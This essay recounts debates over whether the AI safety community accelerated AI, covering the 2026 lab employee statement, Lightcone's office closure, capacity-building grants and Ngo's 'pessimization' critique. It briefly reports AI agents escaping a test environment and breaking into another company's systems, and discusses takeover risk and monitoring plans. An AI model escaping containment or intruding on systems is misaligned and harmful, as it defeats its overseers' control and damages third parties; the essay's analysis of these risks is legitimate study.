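On 28 July employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The list of signatories, as copied by akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 entries that day, some of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, or 47 per cent, while OpenAI employed 330 and Google, a far larger company, 191. Amodei and Carlsmith signed, as did Jack Clark, whose company had not signed petitions in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. He thought it was the most important open letter in years.

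This is good evidence that a lab full of worried people can do something an ordinary company would not, but weaker evidence that the lab will make sacrifices. The 2023 letter had asked companies to stop, while this one asked the government to make stopping possible, so a company could endorse it and keep training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the labs' leaders believe progress may soon have to slow, but that no single lab is in a position to slow down alone.

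Six weeks later one of the signatories, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving the company rather than contribute to the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him on OpenAI and Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused them of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He wrote that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. His colleague Sam Marks added that worry tends to increase with seniority at the company.

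The man who left and the man who stayed agreed about the danger and nearly agreed about the state of the research, but they disagreed about what someone with those beliefs should do. Hubinger's reply is hard to dismiss as marketing, because few companies would choose to advertise this way. But it removes a defence that Anthropic's supporters might have liked to use, that a careful lab would have found out how to make the technology safe by the time it mattered.

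The exchange appalled some outsiders. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the company's staff had admitted to building what they saw as a weapon of mass destruction and declared that they had no interest in stopping. The claim that they had no interest in stopping is unfair to Hubinger, who had signed the July statement. Newport's other complaint is harder to answer. He argued that the danger comes mainly from agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools, and that the labs could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue. On that view, the labs could reduce the danger without waiting for a treaty.

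There is a little evidence that a lab can act alone. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development in the summer of 2026, after some of its agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems, and it stayed in the race. A member of the AI safety community has argued that a leading company should shut down entirely and say it is too worried to continue, because the announcement could shock governments into acting, even though rivals might carry on. No lab has tried this. Tallinn doubts that slowing down alone would help, because the company would just remove itself from the race while others continued.

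Amodei has sought legal limits instead. He called for a slowdown in September, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. These proposals would bind Anthropic too, so they would constrain it more than a signature would. But a leaked bill that the company had drafted gave critics a reason for suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He thought the company could be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

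The prospects for any such law also depend on people who have never shared the community's fears. On the day Coxon resigned, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Altman had made the same argument about Google, and Anthropic had made it about its less careful rivals.

Tallinn now wants more than Amodei does. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in December that "that process needs to stop". In 2023 he had thought that the best thing governments could do was limit the computing power companies may use to train a model. Such a limit has since become harder to design. In the same week as the BBC interview, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit set at that level would have allowed most of them.

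## Lightcone and the growth of the safety community

Anthropic and the other labs could hire people who worried about AI partly because others had already found, trained, paid and housed them. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, did a lot of this work, which the community calls capacity building. In early 2023 its head, Oliver Habryka, closed one of its largest projects because he suspected that growing the community was making the world worse.

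### The Berkeley offices

Lightcone opened its offices in Berkeley, California, in August 2021, for people working on existential risk and for effective altruists and rationalists more generally. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace put the rent at $70,000 a month, food and drink at about $35,000, and contractors at about $5,000. Lightcone's own staff time came to perhaps $75,000 a year. Altogether that is

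70,000 + 35,000 + 5,000 + (75,000 ÷ 12) ≈ $116,000 a month,

or $1.4 million a year. (One reader, JakubK, mistook the staff cost for a monthly figure and got $185,000 a month. Another then argued that the same money could support 50 people in Europe. On the correct total it would be about 31.)

About 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and partygoers. Three small organisations had their main office there. Trainees from MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, came for two and a half months at a time. One reported learning more than three times as fast with so many researchers to talk to.

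Cost had little to do with the closure. Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. In 2022, Lightcone received $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $4 million from FTX's charitable fund.

In messages dated 26 January 2023, Habryka and Pace explained themselves to the people who used the offices. Habryka wrote that the offices had been worth running only if the community was "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". He had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX in November had made him doubt it much more. He could no longer justify work that would "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us". He also thought he would quite likely return to building the community with new conviction.

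Pace's reasons were partly practical. He found that an office left little room for experiment, and that people there rarely started new projects together unless they already knew each other well. He also objected to where the community's resources were going. He named FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic among the main beneficiaries that did not share his values, while organisations he respected more, such as MIRI, had closed or gone without support. He had been letting people into the offices largely because they were in good standing with the community, and had come to believe many of them were there for reasons other than caring about ethics.

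When a reader asked how an office could contribute to another FTX, Pace described a clever, charismatic person with "horrible ethics" who gets in because of a good reputation and recruits talented people for something corrupt. He thought Lightcone would have let Bankman-Fried work from its offices if they had existed five years earlier and he had asked.

### Habryka's broad charge

Someone asked Habryka to say more about how the offices might do harm. He replied that the ideas of AI alignment, together with the effective altruist and rationalist communities, had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was "quite uncertain" about this. It seemed to him that the community had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". (Eight days later Altman wrote his post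 crediting Yudkowsky with much the same thing.)

Habryka also worried about particular parts of the record, including RLHF and Anthropic's strategy. But the most interesting part of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* is a list of fears he wrote in October 2022, before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he cannot have been reacting to either event.

On that list he wrote that one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to get more people excited about AGI and wanting to race towards it, and that learning of the danger did not seem to make people more hesitant. He also wrote that people worried about AGI had been responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI", and inferred that people who think about AGI all day are much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher.

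He also offered another explanation for the second point, though he thought it somewhat less likely. The community may attract people who are unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas, and they might have done well in AI research anyway. If so, its members could have done a large share of the work even if the community itself had little effect. The GPT models fit Habryka's description only partly, because Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who began the project, did not need warnings about extinction to become interested in language models.

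Habryka also suspected that a large share of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make alignment "seem legit". If he was right, a bigger field would mostly make the labs more respectable without making anyone much safer. A commenter named Thomas guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of the field fitted this description. Habryka guessed about 70 per cent, measured by money and full-time staff, and included all of DeepMind's safety work. Rohin Shah, who did some of that work, put the figure for his teams at about 10 per cent. Shah had probably once told Habryka that he and most of the people he worked with were trying to convince others that the problem was real. Shah would have meant his collaborators on a single project, but Habryka conceded that he might well have taken it to mean the whole department, so part of his evidence was probably a misunderstanding.

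His evidence about the community's silence is better because he saw it firsthand. Several influential people had asked him to delete or moderate posts on LessWrong, including posts saying that OpenAI did not seem to take alignment seriously. None of them had first tried to answer the posts in public. Richard Ngo's downvote of Adam Shimi's post about OpenAI seems to have been part of a wider habit.

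### His doubts about his own motives

Habryka also feared that much of his own work over the previous few years had been bad for the world. He worried most about having made LessWrong more respectable, which might have narrowed what people felt able to discuss there.

But he also suspected that much of his gloom came from changes in his social world, which had become more professional and lost things he liked. He thought that people in that position often invent "fancy rationalizations" for preferring the old days. He felt threatened by the growing expectation that anyone in alignment should know advanced machine learning. Effective altruists were recruiting aggressively and, in his view, had displaced many of the rationalists around San Francisco. He regretted giving in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices.

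This is a good reason to discount his general mood, but a weaker reason to discount his claims about the labs, which other people can check against emails, grant records and published papers. He also acted on his doubts by giving up a popular project that his main funder would probably have continued to support.

### What an office in 2023 had to do with it

One commenter, who was building up the field in France, did not understand why the community should close an office now because it may have helped to create OpenAI more than seven years earlier. The commenter argued that Lightcone chose who came in and could have kept out anyone it thought was doing harm.

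One of the post's two authors replied that the harm was continuing. The author said that OpenAI and Anthropic were central players in "an extremely bad AI arms race", and that a "huge component" of the offices had been causing people to work at those companies and supporting them in other ways. The commenter had not known this, and suggested that Lightcone might simply stop doing it.

Pace replied that he had been trying to serve the whole effective altruist community and did not think he could decide alone who belonged to it. He compared himself to someone in a well-run department of a large company. If the chief executive is stealing or the product is unethical, that person still contributes to the company and should act accordingly. He expected that OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies would continue to capture whatever he contributed, if only indirectly.

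JakubK also doubted the connection. As he understood it, the mood in the offices had been strongly against shortening timelines, so he could not see how they would lead anyone to found another lab. He accepted that the community had played a substantial role in founding Anthropic, but was less sure about the other labs. He wrote that important people talking at effective altruist events is quite different from OpenAI not existing without effective altruism. His doubt was reasonable in early 2023, but the founders' emails and Sebastian Mallaby's account of DeepMind have since provided much of the evidence he was asking for.

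His question about the offices never got a full answer, as neither Habryka nor Pace said how many people had gone from them to a lab, or how many of those had gone to work on capabilities. The closure may have withdrawn Lightcone's own labour from the community without doing much to slow the community's growth. One reader understood that the organisations based in the offices had within weeks raised money from the same funders for a new office.

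### How many years?

Habryka had called the effect on timelines "quite large", and a commenter who had moved into safety research from tinkering with AI for fun asked him what that meant. The commenter said six months would be regrettable, but more than ten years would be a terrible indictment. They thought the figure was under four years, because starting AGI development some years earlier brings the finish forward by much less time. The same reasoning applies to most other estimates of this kind.

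Suppose, with invented dates, that the community got serious AGI research going in 2010 and that AGI arrives in 2030. Without the community, the research begins in 2020. But demand from video games and other products has kept chips improving, so researchers start with a hardware overhang and need 13 years instead of 20. AGI then arrives in 2033, which means that starting the research ten years earlier brought AGI forward by only three years.

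Another commenter was "very angry about what happened" and guessed an expected speed-up of about five years, but did not explain the estimate. Habryka thought an expected speed-up of a decade would be "quite extreme". He gave about a 3 per cent chance that things taken seriously by people near the rationalist community had sped up AGI by more than ten years. He did not think AGI was bound to arrive early, so the details of who did what could matter a good deal.

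These two estimates do not conflict. If there is a 3 per cent chance that the speed-up was 15 years, and otherwise it was 4.7 years, the average is

0.03 × 15 + 0.97 × 4.7 ≈ 5 years.

Habryka gave a limit for the extreme case but no best guess. The angry commenter's figure is not far above the two to four years that a much more sympathetic commenter later conceded when discussing Ngo's retrospective. None of the three had a model that others could test.

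A member of the team that revived LessWrong in 2017 was surprised for the opposite reason, having assumed that people were talking about a delay of 10 to 40 years. This person would not trade LessWrong's entire history for five more years before AGI. They recalled that before the revival they had felt under so much pressure that they could hardly think about whether OpenAI was bad for the world. They thought that without the site, people would have put perhaps a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem. Someone replied that they doubted a delay of more than a decade was possible unless hardware had stopped improving, because the experiments would have become cheap enough for someone to try.

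Another reader listed people who would have been working on AI without LessWrong, including Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. The list helps correct the idea that the community invented the field. It is less useful for estimating how much the community sped up AI development, because Hassabis, for one, found his first large investor through the community's circle.

### Asya Bergal's case for more recruits

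Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, continued to believe in capacity building and gave more than $150 million for it in 2025. Asya Bergal works on the 11-person team responsible, which makes up a third of the organisation's capacity for AI grants. In March 2026 she argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the community still greatly undervalues it. She thinks many of the people safety organisations are now hiring, including those joining Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by founding or helping to start organisations that bring in others.

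Her basic argument is that recruiting can nearly double your impact. Suppose you have a 40-year career ahead of you and spend one year of it persuading an equally talented friend to work on the same problem. You do 39 years of work and your friend does 40, for a total of 79 instead of 40. This assumes that such friends can be persuaded.

Bergal's main evidence that they can is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Her team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 11 per cent Yudkowsky's writing. Fifteen people, or 5 per cent, named Lightcone, and most of those meant LessWrong.

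She admits that the team found some of the respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and that people answering a funder's survey may think first of what the funder pays for. Even if we discount the answers heavily for this, the programmes clearly changed what many people did with their lives, but that does not tell us whether the change was good. The respondents included employees of AI labs, and programmes that increase people's impact can increase harm as well as benefit.

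The individual stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* raise the same difficulty. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance until a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships drew him into AI safety. He took a job at Anthropic and is now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu ran a student safety group at Harvard and joined OpenAI's alignment staff. Anyone who believes that safety researchers make labs safer will count both careers as successes, but a critic like Remmelt Ellen, who thinks such people make reckless companies look responsible, will see capacity building as a source of staff for the AGI race.

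### Counting the benefits as broadly as the harms

In an appendix, Bergal lists some ways that capacity building can backfire, such as misrepresenting important ideas to the public, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and empowering people like Bankman-Fried. The list doesn't include speeding up AI, but a commenter raised it, writing that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of capacity building. The commenter thought capacity building had probably been "strongly net negative to date" if those foundings count, but said it wasn't clear that they should.

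Habryka's reply was much milder than his messages of January 2023 might have suggested. He found the commenter's conclusion "pretty plausible" but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts harms broadly enough to include all three labs must count benefits just as broadly. The benefits he had in mind were a public record of long-standing, altruistic concern about AI and a body of ideas that people now turn to when deciding what to do about it. He thought these possibly outweighed the harm of speeding up AI development.

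The rule is sound. A person who blames the Singularity Summit for DeepMind is following a long chain of consequences, from a conference to an investor to a company to a sale. That person also has to count the conference's distant benefits, including the researchers it inspired, what they discovered, and the politicians who eventually listened to them, as well as immediate benefits such as interesting talks. Likewise, a defender who credits the community with the whole field of AI safety cannot dismiss the labs as too remote to count.

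The rule doesn't determine which side is larger, though, and the argument that "it would have happened anyway" has to apply to the benefits too. Once large language models existed and began to frighten people, someone else would presumably have started studying their dangers.

Bergal thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. She agreed with Habryka's rule and doubted that the community had sped AI up so much that a world without the community would have gained much useful time. She thought that world would have faced the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". A world where AGI arrives later can still have less time to prepare if serious work on the problem is delayed even more. Suppose that the community brought AGI forward from 2034 to 2030, and that without it nobody would have worked seriously on the problem until 2026. Counting from 2000, the actual world then gets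 about 30 years of preparation, and the slower world gets eight.

Her argument is strongest if those early decades were well spent, and members of the community disagree about whether they were. If Paul Christiano is right that time is worth most shortly before dangerous AI arrives, then most of the 30 years counts for little, and a world that started late would have missed less than it seems. But somebody had to train the people now doing the work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that he feels the world is somewhat better off every year because of capacity building done that year or the year before.

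Bergal also distinguished the past from the future, arguing that so many people and so much money have now come into AI for commercial reasons that a new training programme can hardly speed it up by much. This is a convincing defence of new grants, whether or not the earlier work was good on balance. An organisation that helped to start a race in 2010 could still do good in 2026 by training people to make it safer. But the defence relies on the race already being crowded, which is partly what the critics complain about.

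### Where the recruits go

Another of Bergal's readers asked how many recruits end up advancing capabilities. Someone replied with figures from MATS, the programme whose trainees had used the Lightcone offices. Of its former participants, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or AI control, 29 per cent did independent alignment research, and 1.4 per cent worked on capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, that is 35 people in safety for each one in capabilities. But a person from MATS gave a lower ratio of 8 to 1, based on tracking careers over time.

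The defence of MATS does not need a ratio anywhere near that good. Take one commenter's illustration, with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers in the world. A programme sends 500 people to each side. The capabilities side grows by 5 per cent and the safety side by 50 per cent. If AGI was ten years away and progress is proportional to the number of researchers, it is now

10 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 9.5 years

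away. The total amount of safety research done before it arrives rises from 10,000 researcher-years to about 14,300. AGI comes six months sooner, but the world has over 40 per cent more safety work to meet it with.

This count assumes that everyone on each side is average and that safety research never helps capabilities. The community's history fits neither assumption well. A similar count in 2018 would have put Amodei and Christiano on the safety side, a year before GPT-2 and four years before training on human feedback helped make ChatGPT usable. One commenter raised a similar concern, that methods for keeping today's models well behaved may speed up progress while doing nothing to make much more powerful systems safe. People who develop such methods count as safety researchers in the MATS figures.

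### What Habryka still thinks is harmful

In 2026, Habryka objected to particular kinds of capacity building. He thought some of it was "predictably extremely good for the world" and some predictably extremely bad, and that the bad work undermined what the good work had achieved. When pressed for a way to tell them apart, he offered a rough test. By this test, work is harmful if it largely sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI systems or gaining personal power, and good if it puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and to get it right.

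His position has changed, though less than it might seem. In 2023 he thought the work of growing the community was likely enough to be harmful that he stopped doing much of it. But he objected even then to growing it "indiscriminately", and he expected that he might return to the work. He now thinks the whole effort may have done more good than harm, but he still objects to supplying the labs with people. By his test, a programme that places safety researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic looks doubtful even if none of them ever works on capabilities.

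The test also favours the sort of work Lightcone does, just as Bergal's argument favours the sort of work she funds. Lightcone has kept running LessWrong and, with a large loan from Jaan Tallinn, has turned an old Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and retreats. The renovation alone cost $7–8 million, roughly three times the total cost of the offices. A reader asked how a grander version of the offices could be a good idea if the offices may have been harmful. Pace answered that the team had never stopped believing in bringing people together in person, but had come to regret investing in the ecosystem that the offices served. Pace said the team now preferred to hold events for many audiences rather than commit to supporting one group.

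## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the labs in this history began as attempts to correct an earlier one. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with AGI. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic after Altman put GPT-3 on sale sooner than Amodei had intended. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI years earlier, started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who helped dismiss Altman in November 2023, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and promised that safe superintelligence would be its only product.

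### How a correction becomes a competitor

The founders usually had a real grievance, and some of the new labs were more careful than the old ones. But worried employees who leave to start a better company also change the company they leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 20 would object to a reckless launch. If 12 of those 20 leave, the share of likely objectors at the old lab falls from 20 per cent to

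8 ÷ 88 ≈ 9 per cent,

and its managers have a new rival to worry about. Richard Ngo thinks Anthropic overlooks an even more direct connection, at least in public. In *What just happened?* he argues that Amodei's racing on OpenAI's behalf did much to create the problem that Amodei now claims to be solving by racing on Anthropic's.

Scott Alexander had made a more general argument against this strategy in early 2023, just after OpenAI published a statement promising more caution as its systems came closer to AGI. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he imagined ExxonMobil putting out an excellent statement on climate change. After talking to the world's top environmentalists, the company promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat, but it will keep selling oil until then.

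People usually justify building powerful systems early by arguing that careful developers need a lead over careless ones. Alexander answered that such leads had not lasted. DeepMind thought it had one until OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought it had one, but within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models, and little-known start-ups soon matched its image generator. In his view, the companies had all moved forward together and used up time that safety research needed.

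Even a lasting lead helps only if the leading lab uses it. A lab that is nine months ahead can stop for nine months to test its system, but then it is no longer ahead. Labs also raise money by showing what they can do, and each impressive release shows rivals what is possible. A lab that wants to keep its lead until systems become dangerous therefore has to give up money and attention before then.

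Some of Alexander's readers disagreed with him. One thought the Exxon comparison was unfair, because oil companies do harm in the ordinary course of business, while OpenAI had used up time but hadn't yet really risked killing everyone. Another argued that many groups were close to the cutting edge, and that if a headlong rush was coming, at least one of them ought to care about alignment. Alexander did not propose fighting OpenAI. He expected people like him to thank the company for its excellent statement and hope very hard that it was telling the truth.

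The essay also reached the Effective Altruism Forum through the post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, where a former climate activist who had once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices wrote that, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the AGI race. The dispute is mostly about those counterfactuals, because the community's most common defence is that the race would have happened anyway.

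### Who else was building

Much of modern AI came from people who would have built it without any warnings about extinction. Google set up a deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011. In December 2012, after AlexNet's success, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their tiny company. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind, the only bidder that the safety community had helped, couldn't keep up and dropped out early. Google won with $44 million.

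Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built every GPT model on it. That December, a team at Baidu reported that a model's error falls along a predictable curve as it gets more training data, two years before OpenAI's scaling laws paper. In 2019 Nvidia trained a language model more than five times the size of GPT-2, and in February 2020, a few months before GPT-3 came out, Microsoft announced a model more than eleven times GPT-2's size. The last two are weaker examples of independent work, because Nvidia copied GPT-2's design and Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI.

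Google also had chatbots long before ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not release either to the public. Two of the engineers behind them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Meta had released a chatbot in August 2022.

Ngo's best example of the community's influence is that AI safety people were deeply involved in "all three of the ChatGPT-like systems developed in 2022". He presumably means ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude. But LaMDA and Character.AI also belong on that list, and their developers had no particular ties to the safety community. So the excuse that somebody else would have built a chatbot is stronger than he allows.

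The same history counts against the view that the *race* was unavoidable. Google held back its chatbots for three years, partly because it worried about what they might say, and then announced a public one within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Meta's chatbot caused no panic. Several companies had the technology but felt little need to hurry until they saw how many people wanted a rival's product.

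One commenter on Ngo's essay extended the unavoidability defence by imagining that, 15 years ago, everyone who feared extinction had refused to do anything that might shorten timelines. Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many academics would have carried on, more slowly and with less focus. The commenter doubted that the extra years would have helped. No lab chief would have spoken publicly about extinction. People warning senators would have looked like outsiders, and the companies would have campaigned against them. Alignment researchers would have been too scared of improving capabilities to study how actual systems worked.

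This defence concedes that there would have been more time, and disputes only how valuable that time would have been. Ngo thought the defence was demoralised because it assumes that people who worry about AI can have little influence on the real decision-makers unless they join them. He thinks a small group able to think clearly can have enormous influence without joining them. Another commenter, who estimated that the community sped up AI by four years or less, relied more on an argument about hardware, saying that companies elsewhere had been scaling up since 2012 and that more computing power can make up for a shortage of ideas.

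Cheaper chips certainly help latecomers, but less quickly than people sometimes suppose. Over the long run, the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years. Take a research group that could spend only a tenth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. If nothing improved except the price of chips, it would have to wait

log₂ 10 × 2.5 ≈ 8.3 years

before it could train the same model. Now suppose that better algorithms also halve the computing required every year (an invented figure). The two trends together are worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 doublings a year, and the wait falls to

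log₂ 10 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.4 years.

Ngo is therefore right to argue, against Karen Hao, that others would eventually have been able to repeat what OpenAI did. But without new algorithms, a poorly funded group might have had to wait most of a decade. New algorithms shorten that wait, and people invent them faster when a field is crowded and rich. The race helped make the field crowded and rich, so it is partly circular to cite the shorter wait as evidence that the race was unavoidable.

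Hao also noticed how heavily OpenAI relied on the belief that AGI was inevitable to justify its work. Amodei told her that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would come, so his team looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties. If they could handle those well, they might be "ready for the bigger leagues". As Hao observes, this makes sense only if AGI is coming regardless. People who are sure of that have a reason to build the next system themselves, which gives their rivals more reason to believe that AGI is coming.

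### Fundamentals or a few people

These arguments rest on two views of what sets the pace of AI. In one, the pace depends on fundamentals such as chips, data, published ideas and the money available to a promising industry, and particular people make little difference. In the other, it depends on a handful of people and products that prompt everyone else to hurry. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* supports the second view for the present, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace even though hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more. But a company that sets the pace can still be replaceable if another is only a few months behind.

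Fundamentals explain the funding cases best, apart from the earliest one. Dustin Moskovitz thinks OpenAI would have found other money without Open Philanthropy's grant, and Jaan Tallinn thinks venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic. Both are defending their own conduct, but investors' behaviour since 2012 makes both claims believable. Fundamentals also partly explain human feedback training, because companies wanted obedient chatbots and would have found some way to get them, though not as soon.

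A few people mattered more in 2010, when Peter Thiel funded work on AGI and hardly any other investor would. The same was true of OpenAI's founding, which began when one man worried about AI emailed another, and of GPT-3, which Amodei made so large despite his colleagues' doubts. In all three cases, people acted before the idea was fashionable, when few others were ready to take their place. ChatGPT falls in between. Chatbots were coming anyway, but the panic followed one product whose makers had expected little from it.

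Lightcone's Berkeley offices are the hardest case to classify. They made no product or discovery, and any effect they had on the pace of AI came through the later careers of several hundred visitors.

### "Pessimization"

Ngo is less interested in how much the community sped up AGI than in how people who feared it ended up helping to build it. He calls this *pessimization*, producing the opposite of one's stated goal. He is confident that people who tend to do this "can't be trusted with great power", and that the same goes for communities that fail to hold them accountable. He is less sure that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences, which he says he can't do reliably.

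He thinks it can happen in several ways. An enemy may set out to ruin your goal. Your warnings may give other people ideas. He thinks this happened with the early safety advocates, who made AGI famous but offered their listeners little to do about it, so much of the interest went into founding labs. Or a group may sabotage its own cause, for instance because its leaders would lose their importance if anyone solved the problem.

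The first half of the explanation in *What just happened?* concerns individuals. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always think of one in which the job they want is good for the world. They can then tell themselves and everyone else that they took the job for that reason. Ngo includes himself, since prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

Members of the AI safety community were very afraid of criticising powerful people, and they also believed they should interpret one another charitably. So when somebody's reasoning looked self-serving, hardly anyone said so in public, and outsiders couldn't tell which arguments were sincere.

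In the comments Ngo illustrated how far this could go. MIRI, and Paul Christiano before he joined OpenAI, worked directly on the hard part of alignment. At OpenAI, Christiano did experiments that were supposed to make such work possible later. Amodei then built larger models that were supposed to make experiments like Christiano's possible. By the end, a person who made language models bigger could pass for a leading example of someone who cared about alignment. Ngo calls this a very stylised history, but the structure is easy to put into numbers. Say that larger models have a 70 per cent chance of leading to useful experiments, that the experiments have a 70 per cent chance of leading to work on the hard problem, and that this work has a 70 per cent chance of helping. The benefit arrives with probability

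0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34,

while the larger models advance capabilities whether or not the rest of the chain holds.

Not everyone finds the word useful. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that ordinary mistakes explain most of what activist movements get wrong, and that it is better to look at those mistakes directly. Its author complained that Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that never errs. Ngo accepted that people could use the concept to demoralise each other. He hopes to describe its mechanisms more precisely, and said that failing to do so would count against the concept.

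People also disagree about what a group has to do to deserve the label. One of Ngo's commenters thought the group must leave its goal worse off than if it had done nothing. Effective altruists would have helped animals more if they had never taken up the distant future, but nobody would say that they pessimized animal welfare. By this standard, the commenter thought, the safety community doesn't deserve the label, because alignment is probably further along, for any given level of capability, than it would be without the community. Another commenter agreed about the community as a whole, but thought many of its members had plausibly done worse than if they had taken an obvious alternative, such as not working on capabilities or not joining the labs. Most of Ngo's evidence supports this more modest charge.

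### Examples from DeepMind and Anthropic

When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, Shane Legg had recently founded two teams there that took AGI much more seriously than the rest of the company did. One worked on making AGI safe, and the other, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team", worked rather secretively on building it. The danger team trained AIs to control figures in simulated worlds. For a while it was developing a huge world called Gaia, where AIs would develop intelligence by hunting and eating each other, as animals once had, though Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. He regards Legg, an early reader of LessWrong who had given talks on the risks of AGI, as a central example of a self-defeating safety strategy.

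A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff said that researchers asked in public about extinction were supposed to call the question unhelpful alarmism out of science fiction, then move on to health and climate. Relaxing the rule took months of campaigning inside the company. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't understand that AGI might be near, not from the top. This fits Ngo's picture of a culture in which people kept quiet, but the cause was corporate public relations more than anything peculiar to the safety community.

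People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's favourite method, reinforcement learning. Ngo thinks they were insincere, because safety researchers at all three labs went on to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That seems too harsh, since someone can believe without contradiction that a language model with a little reinforcement learning added is safer than an agent that learned everything through reinforcement learning.

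His example from Anthropic is more persuasive. The company's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. As Ngo points out, Anthropic had no unsafe assistant to fix. The researchers built one, the predecessor of Claude, so that they would have something to align. They wrote at the time that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so".

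Ngo expects the next case to be automated alignment research, which Anthropic has been pursuing. A model good at alignment research will probably be good at AI research in general, and so at improving its successors. A researcher who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team agreed that the case for such work is very tenuous, and wished people would stop. Another commenter reported that his group had tested a range of safety benchmarks and found about half of them highly correlated with general capability, so a lab could raise its score on those just by building a stronger model.

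Ngo wrote that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier. Within weeks, Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, though he objected to the race in general and to OpenAI as well.

### What his targets reply

Sam Marks of Anthropic gave the most searching reply, because he accepted that the argument applied to him. When he read about Christiano's choices, he thought he would have made the same ones. He wrote that if those choices made things worse, he should change what he does, and that he wasn't going to argue that this time would be different.

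But Marks did not think Ngo had shown that they made things worse. Ngo had listed many ways in which alignment research helped companies sell AI, and had assumed that it did almost no good. Marks suggested several things that could have been worse. Today's AIs could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out reasoning that people can monitor. They are also of some use for vague tasks, such as investigating an incident and reporting what happened, and safety researchers will need help with those.

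Marks also thinks it is basically inevitable that progress in alignment speeds up sales, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. If he is right, the fact that safety research helped the companies is not enough to show that it was a mistake, since even entirely worthwhile research would have helped them.

He asked Ngo to consider the plan that much of this research now serves. Each generation of AI must be safe enough not to take over, and useful enough to help people make the next one safe. If this has any chance of working, small improvements matter a lot. Ngo answered that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a takeover is, so a company can go on believing that its plan is working until the day it fails. A long series of steps is also demanding in itself. With ten generations and a 95 per cent chance of success at each, the chance of getting through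 them all is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

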